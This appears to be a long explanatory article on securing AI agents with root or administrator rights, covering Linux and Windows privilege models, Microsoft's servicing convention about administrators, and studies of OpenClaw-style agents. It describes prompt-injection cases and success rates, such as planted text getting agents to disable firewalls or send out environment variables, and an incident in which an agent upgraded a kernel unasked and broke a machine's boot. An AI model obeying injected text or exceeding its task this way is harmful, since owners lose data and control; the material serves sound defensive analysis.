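# Threat models for AI agents with root or administrator privileges

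## Root privileges, AI agents and threat models

An AI agent with root privileges is a language model that can run commands on a computer under the account that can change almost anything on it. For example, a small company might rent a server for its website and customer database, and the owner might ask an agent to install security fixes every night, restart whatever needs restarting and report problems in the morning. Security fixes replace files that ordinary accounts aren't allowed to change, so the owner would let the agent run any command as root. The same permission would also let the agent read the customer database, delete the backups and switch off the logs.

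By long-standing convention in computer security, an attacker with root privileges has already won, and no protection on that machine is expected to hold. An AI agent with root privileges doesn't fit this convention well. The owner installed the agent and wants it there, so it isn't an attacker. But unlike ordinary administrative software, which does a fixed set of things its programmers specified, the agent decides what to do next each time it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

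### What root permits

This account is called root on Linux and macOS. On Windows, administrators and SYSTEM, the account Windows uses for many of its own services, have equivalent rights. The kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out and controls every program's access to files, memory and devices, whichever account the program runs under. To write to the disk, for example, a program must make a system call, and the kernel either performs the write or returns an error.

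On Linux, each file has an owner, a group and three sets of permission bits for reading, writing and executing, according to the manual page *path_resolution(7)*. The kernel uses the first set if the user ID of the process (the running program) matches the owner, the second if one of its group IDs matches the group, and the third otherwise. Root, whose user ID is 0, bypasses these checks, except that it can execute a file only if at least one of the three execute bits is on. Windows also checks users and groups, but in a more elaborate way. According to Microsoft, each thread of a program carries a token that identifies its user and groups, and each protected object has a list of entries that allow or deny rights to particular users and groups. The system goes down the list until it reaches a decision or runs out of entries.

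Root's powers extend well beyond files. Linux divides them into units called capabilities, and the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* lists what each one permits. The permitted operations include loading new modules into the kernel, reading and writing other programs' memory, reconfiguring the firewall, setting the clock, and turning the kernel's audit records on or off. The division is meant to limit damage, because a compromised program with two or three capabilities can do less harm than one running as full root. But so many operations depend on a single capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, that the manual's advice to kernel developers describes it as plausibly "the new root".

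These components form a stack, with applications at the top, the kernel beneath them and the physical hardware at the bottom. A rented server usually also has a hypervisor between the kernel and the hardware, which gives each virtual machine its virtual hardware and separates it from other virtual machines. Each layer depends on those below it and can generally interfere with those above. The host is the machine on which the agent's commands run, and a guest is a virtual machine running on another host.

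A root process runs in the processor's restricted mode and makes system calls, like any other application. The term "ring 0", which names the processor's most privileged mode, therefore does not literally describe an agent running as root. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a metaphor for the way a model's output runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent, while nothing inside the agent divides that authority further. The metaphor is nearly literal when that user is root, because root can load code that runs in the kernel.

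### From a piece of text to a changed file

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that writes a file or runs a shell command. The model only generates tool calls, and an ordinary program, the agent runtime, executes them and supplies the model's context. With the loop described in the paper, one night on the update server goes roughly as follows.

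1. A timer wakes the runtime, which assembles a prompt out of the owner's standing instructions, the agent's stored memory and descriptions of the available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model asks for a list of outdated packages, and then for the release notes of a new version of the web server. The runtime fetches both and appends them to the conversation, which now holds text from the owner, from the machine and from whoever wrote the release notes.
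3. The model returns a structured piece of text that names the shell tool and gives, as its argument, the command to install the new version.
4. The runtime parses this text. Depending on its settings it may ask a person to approve the call. It then starts a shell to run the command, and the shell inherits the runtime's user ID, here 0.
5. The installer asks the kernel to open a system file for writing. The user ID is 0, so the kernel opens it.
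6. The installer's output goes back into the conversation, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its limit on steps.

The model often runs on another company's computers. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code sends prompts and the files the model reads to Anthropic's servers, or to another provider the customer has chosen, whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox. In that case, the model that chooses the commands has no account or process on the owner's server, and the kernel there deals only with the runtime and the programs it starts.

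On both Linux and Windows, the kernel decides whether to permit a request based on the process's identity, the object and the operation, without considering the reason for the request. Suppose the release notes had contained a sentence asking AI agents to create an extra administrator account for "support", and the model had complied. The runtime would have parsed the call and started the shell in the same way, and the kernel would have found the same user ID 0 and permitted the change. An audit record of system calls could show the new account, but the sentence that prompted it would appear only in the agent's own transcript, if the agent kept one.

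Such a sentence is a prompt injection, meaning text in material the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to how agents are built. The system prompt, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach one model, which cannot reliably tell them apart. How often the attack succeeds depends on the model and the setting. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, put instructions into repository files that a minimal agent built on GPT-5.1 would read, and with no defences in place the agent behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs. Ten runs on a superseded model cannot establish a rate for today's agents, but they show that the attack can work without any bug in the software around the model. The general pattern is what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a privileged program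 that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority.

The runtime can refuse a call before it reaches the kernel, but this refusal is weaker than a kernel's, as Li and colleagues found when they tested three command-line coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The checks applied to individual tools rather than the whole process, so a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell, because the account had permission to write the file. In their view, approval prompts and sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, but only at its outer boundary.

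### Principals, boundaries and threat models

A principal is the identity that an action runs under and that the system checks. On the update server, the runtime, the shell and the installer all run as one principal, root, but several people may be behind an action. The documentation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, assumes one trusted operator and warns that if several people can message the agent, each of them can direct its use of the same permissions. Through prompt injection, the author of a web page the agent reads may also direct it, and the resulting actions still run under the same account.

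A threat model specifies what a design protects, from whom, what powers the attackers have, and which components are assumed to be sound. Goel's threat model for privileged agents assumes that the agent is benign but fallible, that the infrastructure works as designed, and that attackers can influence the agent through text it reads but cannot alter its code or the machines it runs on. Under these assumptions, the danger comes from authority beyond what the task requires. That describes the update server well as far as blunders and injections go, but it leaves out an agent that pursues harmful ends of its own. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) drops the assumption of good behaviour. It treats the model as a potential attacker and calls for every interface within the model's reach to withstand hostile use, as a kernel must withstand whatever system calls a hostile program makes.

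Under every threat model, defenders have to rely on something. The US standards agency NIST defines the *trusted computing base (TCB)* in its glossary as all the protection mechanisms of a computer, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce its security policy. The TCB therefore consists of the components whose failure would break the system's security. A component is "trusted" in this sense if the system's security depends on it, even if the component is thoroughly unreliable.

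Which components can be trusted depends on the adversary, so a host kernel can be trusted in one consistent design and untrusted in another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy, and the reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action according to that policy, among the trusted components, but excludes the model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes an adversary who controls the cloud provider's machines, so it also excludes the host operating system and the hypervisor. It relies instead on processors built to shield a guest's memory from the machine's operator, and on a runtime system that isolates the agents and mediates their interactions with the outside.

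This line is harder to draw when an agent has root. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base of Windows because they control the device's security and can disable its protections. An owner who makes an agent an administrator therefore adds it to the trusted computing base, intentionally or not. This matters for designs that assume a weaker agent. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) covers attacks on an agent's self-state, the stored memory, instructions and settings that shape its later behaviour. The attacker has no access to the host and only places text where the agent will read it. The paper assumes that this succeeds and that the agent then acts for the attacker under its own principal. It can still rely on monitoring, backups and policy enforcement because these run under a different principal and the agent has no legitimate write access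 to them. That premise no longer holds if the agent has root on the machine that hosts those components.

The last term is security boundary, which Microsoft defines as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. Microsoft publishes a list of the boundaries it intends to repair when someone breaks them, including those between an ordinary program and the kernel and between two virtual machines. Some mechanisms make attacks harder but are not on the list, and by default Microsoft does not issue security updates for ways around them.

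### Three arrangements called root access

People say that an agent "has root" in at least three different situations, and the threat model differs in each.

An agent may have root on a machine that matters in itself, such as a personal computer or the server with the customer database. The blast radius, meaning everything the agent could damage or disclose by acting wrongly, then includes the whole machine and any other systems that can be accessed with the passwords and keys stored on it. Makers of agents disagree about how much to restrict them in this situation. By default, OpenClaw lets the agent run commands on the host without asking for approval, which its documentation describes as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. The commands run under the account that started the agent, which need not be root. Claude Code has a mode that skips its permission prompts, but on Linux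 and macOS it won't start in that mode as root.

An agent may also have root inside a disposable virtual machine. It can do anything to the guest, including changing the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor separates it from the host and the other guests, and the owner can delete the guest afterwards. The agent does have root access, but the damage it could do depends on the data, credentials and network connections that someone has put within the guest's reach. Root inside a container is different because a container shares its host's kernel.

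The third arrangement is an ordinary account that can obtain root on request. Linux does this through programs such as sudo, which run with root's identity whoever starts them. Windows uses a consent prompt called User Account Control. Both deliberately allow elevation of privilege, which means gaining a power that one did not previously have. If the account can elevate without a password, the agent can become root with a single command, which for most purposes is equivalent to having root outright. If a person must approve each request, the protection depends on how attentively that person reviews it. Microsoft classifies User Account Control as defence in depth, not as a security boundary that it commits to fixing. A stricter variant replaces the general request with a privileged helper, a small separate program that performs a fixed list of administrative actions for an agent that has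 no such rights itself.

The owner of the update server could have chosen any of these. How much the choice matters depends on whether the old convention about administrators applies to an agent that the owner deliberately gave access, how designers can change the machine's setup or the agent's rights in response, and where the comparison between a manipulated agent and a compromised operating system fails.

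## The convention that an attacker with administrator rights has already won

Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows, which it uses to decide which flaws to fix, clearly reflect this convention. Microsoft considers whether a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough. If it meets both conditions, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, Microsoft by default only considers a fix for a later version of Windows, though it allows exceptions.

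The kernel boundary protects the kernel's code and data only against programs without administrator rights. Microsoft says there is no such boundary between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, since administrators belong to the trusted computing base and can even uninstall security updates. Microsoft added this exclusion in January 2019, four months after it first published the criteria. The exclusion covers any attack that starts from administrator rights, whether over one machine or an organisation's whole network.

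The exclusion also applies to other protections. Microsoft built shielded virtual machines to protect a guest's secrets from a malicious administrator of the host. This protection depends on that administrator being unable to compromise the host's kernel, so by default Microsoft doesn't fix ways around it either.

Microsoft sets out the severity of each kind of flaw in a companion document called its bug bar. For memory corruption, it counts flaws in code that non-administrators can reach. Microsoft writes that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition", although they are still reliability issues.

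The idea is older than either document. In 2000 Microsoft's security response team wrote the *10 Immutable Laws of Security*, a list of problems that no software vendor could fix. Under the second law, a computer stops being yours once a "bad guy" can alter its operating system. The sixth law reads: "A computer is only as secure as the administrator is trustworthy." Both survive almost word for word in a later version, Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security*, but the first law is weaker. It originally held that a computer was no longer yours if you ran a bad guy's program on it, and the later version holds that it is no longer "solely" yours. A likely reason is that Windows changed. As Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1* explains, any program on Windows 98 had full control of the computer. Windows NT 4.0 had a much stronger security model, but running a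 program as administrator reduced its isolation to the level of Windows 98.

The most readable statements of this convention come from Raymond Chen, a Microsoft engineer who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years and answers mistaken vulnerability reports on his blog. He reuses a line from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as a title for these posts. Raymond Chen (2010), in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, discussed a flaw that only administrators could trigger in a kernel driver, which is software that runs inside the kernel, usually to operate a device. Chen agreed that the flaw was a bug and should be fixed, but not that it was a security bug, since an administrator who wants to do harm doesn't need such a complicated method. He was still receiving similar reports in July 2026, when he answered one in which the attacker disabled two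 security features by editing settings that only an administrator can edit. He compared the report to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

### The file planted in the system directory

Chen's *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side* shows how many ideas the convention combines. It discusses a researcher's report that a program was vulnerable to DLL planting. A DLL is a file of shared code that a program loads while it runs. The attacker plants a rogue file where the program will look for a genuine one, and the program then runs the attacker's code with the program's rights. In this report, the rogue file had to be in the Windows system directory, which only someone with administrator rights can write to.

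Chen rejected the report because the attacker had gone "from administrator to… administrator". The researcher objected that obtaining administrator rights is trivial and that nearly all malware does so early on. Chen replied that even if this were true, defending against a compromised administrator is pointless, because the administrator could disable any defence the program contained.

Chen is making two separate arguments. When he points out that the attacker gained nothing, he is applying a rule for sorting bug reports, under which there is no vulnerability if the attacker could do the same things before the attack as afterwards. A vendor can use this rule to decide which component, if any, is at fault. When he calls the defence pointless, he is claiming that nobody can build a defence that holds if the attacker can alter the thing that enforces it.

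The planted file would point to a vulnerability if some details were different. Suppose the program also looked for its DLL in a folder that any user can write to, and an administrator sometimes ran the program. An ordinary user could plant the file there and wait for the code to run as administrator. Under the sorting rule, the program would then have a vulnerability, because the attacker would have gained administrator rights. If instead a faulty installer let ordinary users place files in the system directory, the vulnerability would be in the installer.

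If the file stays in the protected system directory, the program's author could add a check so that the program loads only files with a valid digital signature. The sorting rule gives no reason to object to this check, but the impossibility claim does, because the attacker is an administrator and can replace the program with a copy that lacks it. That objection would fail if the check ran in a component that an administrator could not change.

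### The argument for the sorting rule

Simon Farnsworth described the pattern of these reports in four steps in a comment on a January 2024 post by Chen. An attacker has permission to do something. A component cannot do that thing unless someone with that permission modifies it. The attacker modifies the component to do it. The attacker then reports a vulnerability in the component.

The case for rejecting such a report is that a fix would protect nobody, because the attacker would do the same thing directly with the permission they had from the start. The report also draws attention away from where a fix could help. In the January 2024 case, the supposed attack overwrote a value in another program's memory. The researcher said a real attacker would first find some other flaw that allowed such writing, and Chen replied that the other flaw was then the real vulnerability. He made a similar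 point in 2026 with the film hero who slips into the enemy base to turn off its shields, where the weakness is in whatever was supposed to guard the switch.

The same reasoning applies to users without administrator rights. Chen's 2023 post in the series concerned an attack on a user that began by changing a configuration file in that user's own folder. Anyone who can change that file can already act as that user, so the attacker gains nothing, even if the account has no administrative powers and the kernel's protections against it remain fully in force.

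The rule requires an accurate account of the access an attacker starts with, and Microsoft has got this wrong. A programmer named Paget showed that a program on an ordinary user's desktop could take control of more privileged programs by sending them window messages, which he called a Shatter attack. According to ITPro Today's *Win32 Shatter Attack and the Laptop of the Month*, a Microsoft representative replied that the attacker must already have run a program on the machine or had access to it, and so had already crossed a security boundary. This reply appealed to the first immutable law, but Paget's program started with an ordinary user's rights and ended with elevated system privileges, which is the gain the rule is meant to identify. By contrast, CIRCL's *CVE-2004-0207* (2004), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, later recorded another Shatter-style flaw in Windows as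 a vulnerability that lets local users gain privileges.

The convention also depends on which machines the attack affects. In a 2015 post, Chen dismissed a report that administrators could do something reserved for SYSTEM. He called the distinction between the two "formal and not practical", since administrators have plenty of easier ways to act as SYSTEM. But he added that before dismissing such a report, one has to check that the attack affects only the current machine, a condition that people who quote the convention tend to leave out. If an administrator of one office computer can use the attack to take control of a colleague's computer, they have gained something, and the report can't be dismissed on the grounds that they had already won.

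### The argument for impossibility

The impossibility claim rests on an argument in Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might write a hostile program. The report proposed a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism and gave a reason for each.

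1. It must be tamper-proof, because once someone can tamper with it, its decisions are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the checks for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and open to complete testing.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

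Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer then on sale, which ran the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, including when the operating system was acting for a user. The check was therefore not always invoked. Counting the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. Penetration teams had also broken into it repeatedly.

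The same reasoning applies to an administrator. Suppose a server's owner wants a rule that not even the administrator can break, such as a ban on deleting the audit log. Some component, perhaps the kernel, has to enforce the rule. If the administrator can load code into the kernel, replace its files on disk or edit the settings it reads at startup, the kernel is not tamper-proof against the administrator, who can remove the rule and then delete the log. The owner could add another component to guard the kernel, but that component would also need protection from the administrator. Unless this chain of guards ends at something on the machine that the administrator cannot alter, no rule on that machine binds the administrator.

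Anderson's second requirement leads to the same conclusion. A program that is exempt from the checks is part of the security apparatus, so if administrators are exempt, every program they run is part of it too. Microsoft's decision to count administrators in the trusted computing base of Windows follows this logic. The drawback is that nobody can completely test everything an administrator might run.

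The argument is sound, but it shows only that no defence holds against an attacker who can alter the enforcer. Whether an administrator can do that depends on how the machine works. Microsoft itself limits the exclusion to the main Windows kernel. It promises to defend the Secure Kernel, a separate kernel that the hypervisor keeps out of the main one's reach, and in May 2026 it added a commitment that an "admin-level attacker" cannot extract certain protected cryptographic keys in readable form. In a comment on Chen's April 2024 post, Markus Kuhn pointed out that recent versions of macOS don't allow even root to change the operating system's own files.

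So "an attacker with administrator rights has already won" is a good summary of the impossibility claim only for a machine on which administrator rights give control of every layer. For any other machine, it leaves out the step that has to be checked, which is whether administrator rights give that control.

The argument also concerns an administrator who is deliberately trying to get around the defence. In the April 2024 post, a researcher had found a setting that would permanently corrupt Windows if an administrator gave it a bad value. The researcher argued that the system should prevent this, just as it makes some other settings read-only even for administrators. Chen answered that such measures are for safety, not security, and compared them to the cover over an emergency shutoff switch, which stops people from pulling the switch by accident but not on purpose. He thought such a protection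 would be reasonable. It could be quite valuable against an administrator who makes mistakes, as an AI agent with root may well do.

### The dispute over administrator-to-kernel flaws

Microsoft has spent years defending the Windows kernel against administrators, which suggests that the defense has some value. Landau's *Forget vulnerable drivers* traces the effort to 2007, when 64-bit Windows Vista began to require a valid signature on kernel drivers, so administrators could no longer instantly load any code they liked into the kernel. Secure Boot and related checks later prevented malware with administrator rights from replacing the software that starts the machine. Attackers then began loading a genuine, signed driver with a known flaw into the kernel and exploiting the flaw. Microsoft responded with a blocklist of such drivers, which has been on by default since the 2022 release of Windows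 11.

Gabriel Landau works for Elastic, which sells security software that attackers with kernel access try to disable, so he has both first-hand knowledge and a commercial interest. In September 2022 he reported two unpatched flaws to Microsoft that together let an attacker with administrator rights reach the kernel. Microsoft's response team replied that the attacks required administrative privileges and so did not "meet our bar for immediate servicing". Microsoft had fixed neither flaw more than eleven months later. The team that makes Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus product, contacted Landau only after he had announced a conference talk on the flaws, and he concluded that nobody had told the team that a protection it relied on could fail.

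Landau complains that Microsoft blocks other companies' drivers because they let administrators modify the kernel's memory, but declines to fix flaws in Windows that let administrators do the same. He published working tools to press the point. Microsoft's current criteria list Secure Boot among the features whose flaws it intends to repair, and its bug bar rates a bypass as "Important", so Landau's description of Secure Boot as something Microsoft treats only as defence in depth needs correcting. A commenter on Chen's August 2024 post cited a Secure Boot flaw that Microsoft accepted as a security bug even though exploiting it required write access to the startup settings.

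The complaint reflects a disagreement about the sorting rule. Chen argued in 2010 that an administrator who attacks the kernel gains nothing of interest. Landau lists things that malware can do from the kernel but normally can't do with administrator rights alone. It can shut down protected antivirus processes, stop monitoring tools from seeing what happens on the machine, hide its own files and read credentials that Windows otherwise protects. If he is right, comparing what the attacker could do before and after the attack shows a gain.

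Both descriptions can be accurate, because the size of the gain depends on what else Microsoft has closed off. Chen argued in 2015 that the line between administrator and SYSTEM is only formal because administrators have many easy ways across it. The same was roughly true of the kernel when any administrator could load any driver. Each time Microsoft removes an easy way in, an administrator without an exploit can do less and the remaining flaws are worth more to an attacker, so the old verdict on administrator-to-kernel flaws is less true than it was.

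A case from 2024 gives some idea of how much attackers who already have administrator rights will invest in reaching the kernel. The antivirus company Avast found that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, was exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a driver that comes with Windows. Lazarus already had administrator rights on the machines and used the flaw to reach the kernel and interfere with security software, including Microsoft's. Vojtěšek suggests in *Lazarus and the FudModule Rootkit* that the group wanted above all to avoid notice, since exploiting a driver already on the machine meant it did not have to load a suspicious one. Avast reported the flaw in August 2023, and Microsoft fixed it in February 2024 as CVE-2024-21338. Microsoft's first notice did not mention that the flaw was being exploited, but the company added this later, according to SecurityWeek's *Windows Zero-Day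 Exploited by North Korean Hackers in Rootkit Attack*.

This repair does not prove that Microsoft has abandoned its own convention. According to Vojtěšek, the driver accepted the dangerous request from a Windows service account with fewer rights than an administrator, while administrators themselves lacked the necessary permission. Lazarus, which was running with higher rights, impersonated that account just before the attack. Strictly speaking, the flaw led from a limited service account to the kernel, which is a gain in privilege under any version of the sorting rule. Microsoft rated the attack as requiring only low privileges. Vojtěšek still thinks the flaw "may only barely meet" the servicing criteria, and he calls it an administrator-to-kernel flaw because that is how Lazarus used it.

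Vojtěšek also makes the best case for leaving Microsoft some discretion, although he welcomed the repair. If Microsoft called the line between administrator and kernel a boundary, customers would reasonably expect it to hold, and they would have a false sense of security. Attackers can still cross it by bringing vulnerable drivers. Researchers at Carbon Black, another security company, had recently scanned signed drivers in bulk and found 34 separate vulnerabilities across more than 200 of them. Repairing the drivers doesn't help much, because an attacker can bring the old version.

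Microsoft presents the blocklist as a way to harden systems against flawed drivers from other companies, but it warns in *KB5020779—The vulnerable driver blocklist after the October 2022 preview release* that blocking a driver can make a device or program malfunction and, in rare cases, crash Windows. It therefore weighs security against compatibility and doesn't guarantee that the list will catch every vulnerable driver. Users can also switch the list off. Administrators can uninstall security updates too, so a repaired flaw may come back on a machine whose administrator is the attacker.

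Although these are good reasons not to promise a boundary, they don't justify ignoring a particular flaw, and Landau's argument is stronger on this point. Once Microsoft repairs a flaw in a driver that comes with Windows, attackers can't use it on updated machines. Vojtěšek expected the February 2024 repair to force Lazarus either to find another unknown flaw, at considerable expense, or to return to methods that defenders notice more easily. Landau concedes that defending the kernel against administrators is hard and will remain an arms race. He wants Microsoft to repair such flaws before criminals use them, not to guarantee that there are none. Microsoft's criteria already permit this, since they let the company decide whether to address each report according to the risk. But researchers can't predict those decisions, and Landau believes that only the publication of ready-made attack tools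 moves Microsoft to act. A policy that gives researchers that impression encourages them to publish such tools.

### The trustworthy administrator

When nothing on a machine can restrain its administrator, security depends on who gets the job. In its explanation of the sixth immutable law, Microsoft therefore advised companies to check the references of anyone they hire as an administrator, consider regular background checks, and hold temporary staff and contractors to the same standard. It also advised having two people present when someone installs or upgrades software, and giving each administrator a separate account so that it is clear who did what. Finally, Microsoft suggested keeping one system's audit data on a second system with different administrators. This is the only measure on the list that would still work if the vetting failed, because the untrustworthy administrator would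 have no power over the machine that holds the record.

The owner of the update server has given this job to an agent whose next command may depend on release notes that a stranger wrote. The owner could learn something about how the agent behaves by checking its past record, but rather less about how it will behave after reading a text it has never been shown.

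## How an agent with root comes to do harm

An agent with root can do harm by making a mistake, being tricked, losing control of its account to someone else, or concluding that the harmful action is part of its job. A human administrator might wipe a database for the same four reasons. These causes differ in who, if anyone, wants the harm and in what that party needs beforehand. Krebs on Security (2026) writes that AI assistants blur the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". Most incidents can still be classified more specifically by these four causes, though a few have two at once.

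### Error

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, wanted to connect from his laptop to his desktop but didn't know the desktop's address on his network. He gave the job to an agent, then walked away and forgot about it. According to a statement that Red Sky Alliance reprints, he had expected the agent to scan the network, find the computer and stop.

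Ten minutes later, according to his account quoted by Neowin, Shlegeris found that the agent had located the desktop, logged in, looked around and started upgrading software, including the Linux kernel. When the package manager took too long, the agent investigated why. The upgrade eventually succeeded, but the machine still didn't have the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris was amused enough to let it carry on, and afterwards the computer no longer started.

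Nobody wanted this outcome, and no outsider was involved; the owner had provided all the access. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, the laptop held keys that opened the desktop without a password, and Shlegeris's account there could use sudo, which gave the agent full access. If the account had lacked sudo rights, the kernel would have blocked the changes to packages and boot settings that broke the computer, and the agent would have received an error message.

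The evidence is Shlegeris's own account, which the outlets repeat. The incident is weak evidence about whether supervision would have helped, since he noticed the agent working and chose not to stop it. It also combines overreach with error, because the agent began an upgrade nobody had asked for and only later made a mistake with the boot settings.

More recent accounts give less detail. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026), in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, write that OpenClaw has failed several times through its own mistaken decisions. In one of their examples, a user asks it to organise and archive old emails, and it deletes many of them as expired. In another, a user asks it to back up a database and clear out expired logs, and it deletes logs that were still current. The examples include no dates or named users, so they are better read as illustrations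 than as documented incidents. Neither requires root, since access to the mailbox or the database would be enough, although on the update server root would include access to the database, the logs and any backups stored there.

In an experiment by Goel, an agent given tasks that required only reading and writing files used the shell anyway in four of ten runs. None of those runs leaked a secret, so the result shows a tendency to use more power than the task requires but doesn't measure how often this causes damage. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, in which 58.9% of the agent's behaviour was safe overall, but none of it was safe when the user's intentions were ambiguous. Shlegeris's request was ambiguous in this way because it didn't specify where the agent should stop.

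### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker uses text to get the agent to do harm with its own privileges. The attacker doesn't need an account on the machine, only a way to put text where the agent will read it, such as an email, a shared document or a public code repository. If an agent with root follows the injected instructions, the kernel will permit almost any action they specify.

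Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested this on a working system. They installed OpenClaw on a rented Ubuntu server and connected it to test accounts for email and three chat services, and to a wallet that held a small amount of cryptocurrency. They then ran 169 attacks on each of five models. Each attack combined a channel, a way of presenting the instruction and one of five goals:

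- sending an outsider information about wallet files;
- switching off the server's firewall and automatic security updates;
- downloading and running an attacker's script;
- forwarding a summary of private emails;
- transferring cryptocurrency.

An attack counted as a success if the planted text influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model, GPT-5.3, judged the records. Where a goal had a concrete effect, the team also checked for it, for example by looking at outgoing emails, transactions and the state of the firewall.

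| Channel | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% (all five models) | 100% (all five models) |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (the other four) |
| Document on the server | 50 | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |
| Email | 50 | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| Public tutorial page | 50 | 0% (four models) | 20% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
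| All channels | 169 | 10.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 29.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The group-chat result reflects a fault in the runtime more than in the models. OpenClaw labelled emails and files as tool results when it passed them to the model, but it gave messages from a chat group the same label as the owner's own messages. By default anyone in the group could address the agent, and the model had little to distinguish a stranger in the group from the owner.

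Zhao and colleagues don't name the account that OpenClaw ran under, but their results imply that it could act as root. Switching off the firewall on Ubuntu requires administrator rights, and every group-chat attack succeeded, including the fifteen aimed at the firewall (five models on each of three chat services). By the paper's definition of success, the agent switched off the firewall all fifteen times. However, the judging model's instructions also let it count concrete steps towards a goal as success, so some of the fifteen may have been only attempts. The other goals didn't require root, because an ordinary account with access to the mailbox and the wallet could have achieved them.

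In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models. They drew the scenarios from two catalogues of attack techniques from MITRE, a US research organisation: ATT&CK for conventional systems and ATLAS for AI systems. Without the extra defence they later proposed, the share of scenarios that the system blocked ranged from 83% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 17% with DeepSeek V3.2. In one injection scenario, the user asked for a summary of a file containing hidden text that told the agent to send the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and keys, to an outside server. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused, GPT-5.3 Codex behaved inconsistently, and Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 complied. The team simulated some of the riskiest operations for safety, so in those cases it saw what the agent attempted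 but not whether a real machine would have allowed it.

The team considered sandbox escape the most critical weakness, with agents blocking only 17% of attempts on average. The sandbox here was just a folder that the agent was supposed to stay in, not a container. Each of the category's three scenarios led the agent to a file outside that folder. Across six models, 17% is equivalent to three blocked attempts out of eighteen. Any ordinary account can normally read two of the three target files, so the kernel would have allowed those reads whether or not the agent had root.

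Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, ran 205 tests on OpenClaw and five commercial products derived from it. Most of the tests appear to give the agent a hostile request directly, so they measure whether it will help an attacker who can already give it orders. The overall attack success rate ranged from 16% for MaxClaw to 55% for Tencent's QClaw. The agents complied most often with requests to gather information. Success rates were 50% to 100% for reconnaissance (collecting information to plan an attack) and 48% to 83% for discovery (exploring a system from the inside). Requests to create a lasting way back into the system succeeded 0% to 25% of the time. The products differed most in their handling of credentials (0% to 86%) and in sending data out (0% to 80%).

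One of the thirteen categories was obtaining root or other higher privileges, where success rates ranged from 10% to 70%. This test makes little sense for an agent that already has root. The category also included very mild requests. A typical success for one product, KimiClaw, was listing the commands the account could run through sudo, which gives an attacker useful information but no new rights.

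### Why the success rates cannot be compared

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to live accounts with Gmail and the payment company Stripe. They designed twelve harmful outcomes, such as leaking private data or losing money, and looked for outside evidence of each, such as an email arriving or Stripe confirming a refund. They counted a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation.

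Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 each appear in more than one of these evaluations. The table shows how often the attack or harmful request succeeded when OpenClaw used each model. The column for Shan and colleagues is 100% minus their blocking rate. The last column adds up the paper's results by category, for a total of 50 successes in 205 tests.

| Model | Zhao and colleagues | Shan and colleagues | *Your Agent, Their Asset*, before tampering | *A Systematic Security Evaluation* |
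|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 17.0% | 10.0% | not listed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 76.6% | 36.7% | not listed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 72.3% | not listed | 24.4% |

Kimi K2.5 appeared four times as dangerous in one study as in another because the studies counted different outcomes and gave the attacker different starting positions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* counts an agent as passing if it asks "are you sure?", while *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* counts an agent as failing if it reads a file outside its folder. In some tests the hostile text arrived in an email, and in others it came from the person giving the agent orders.

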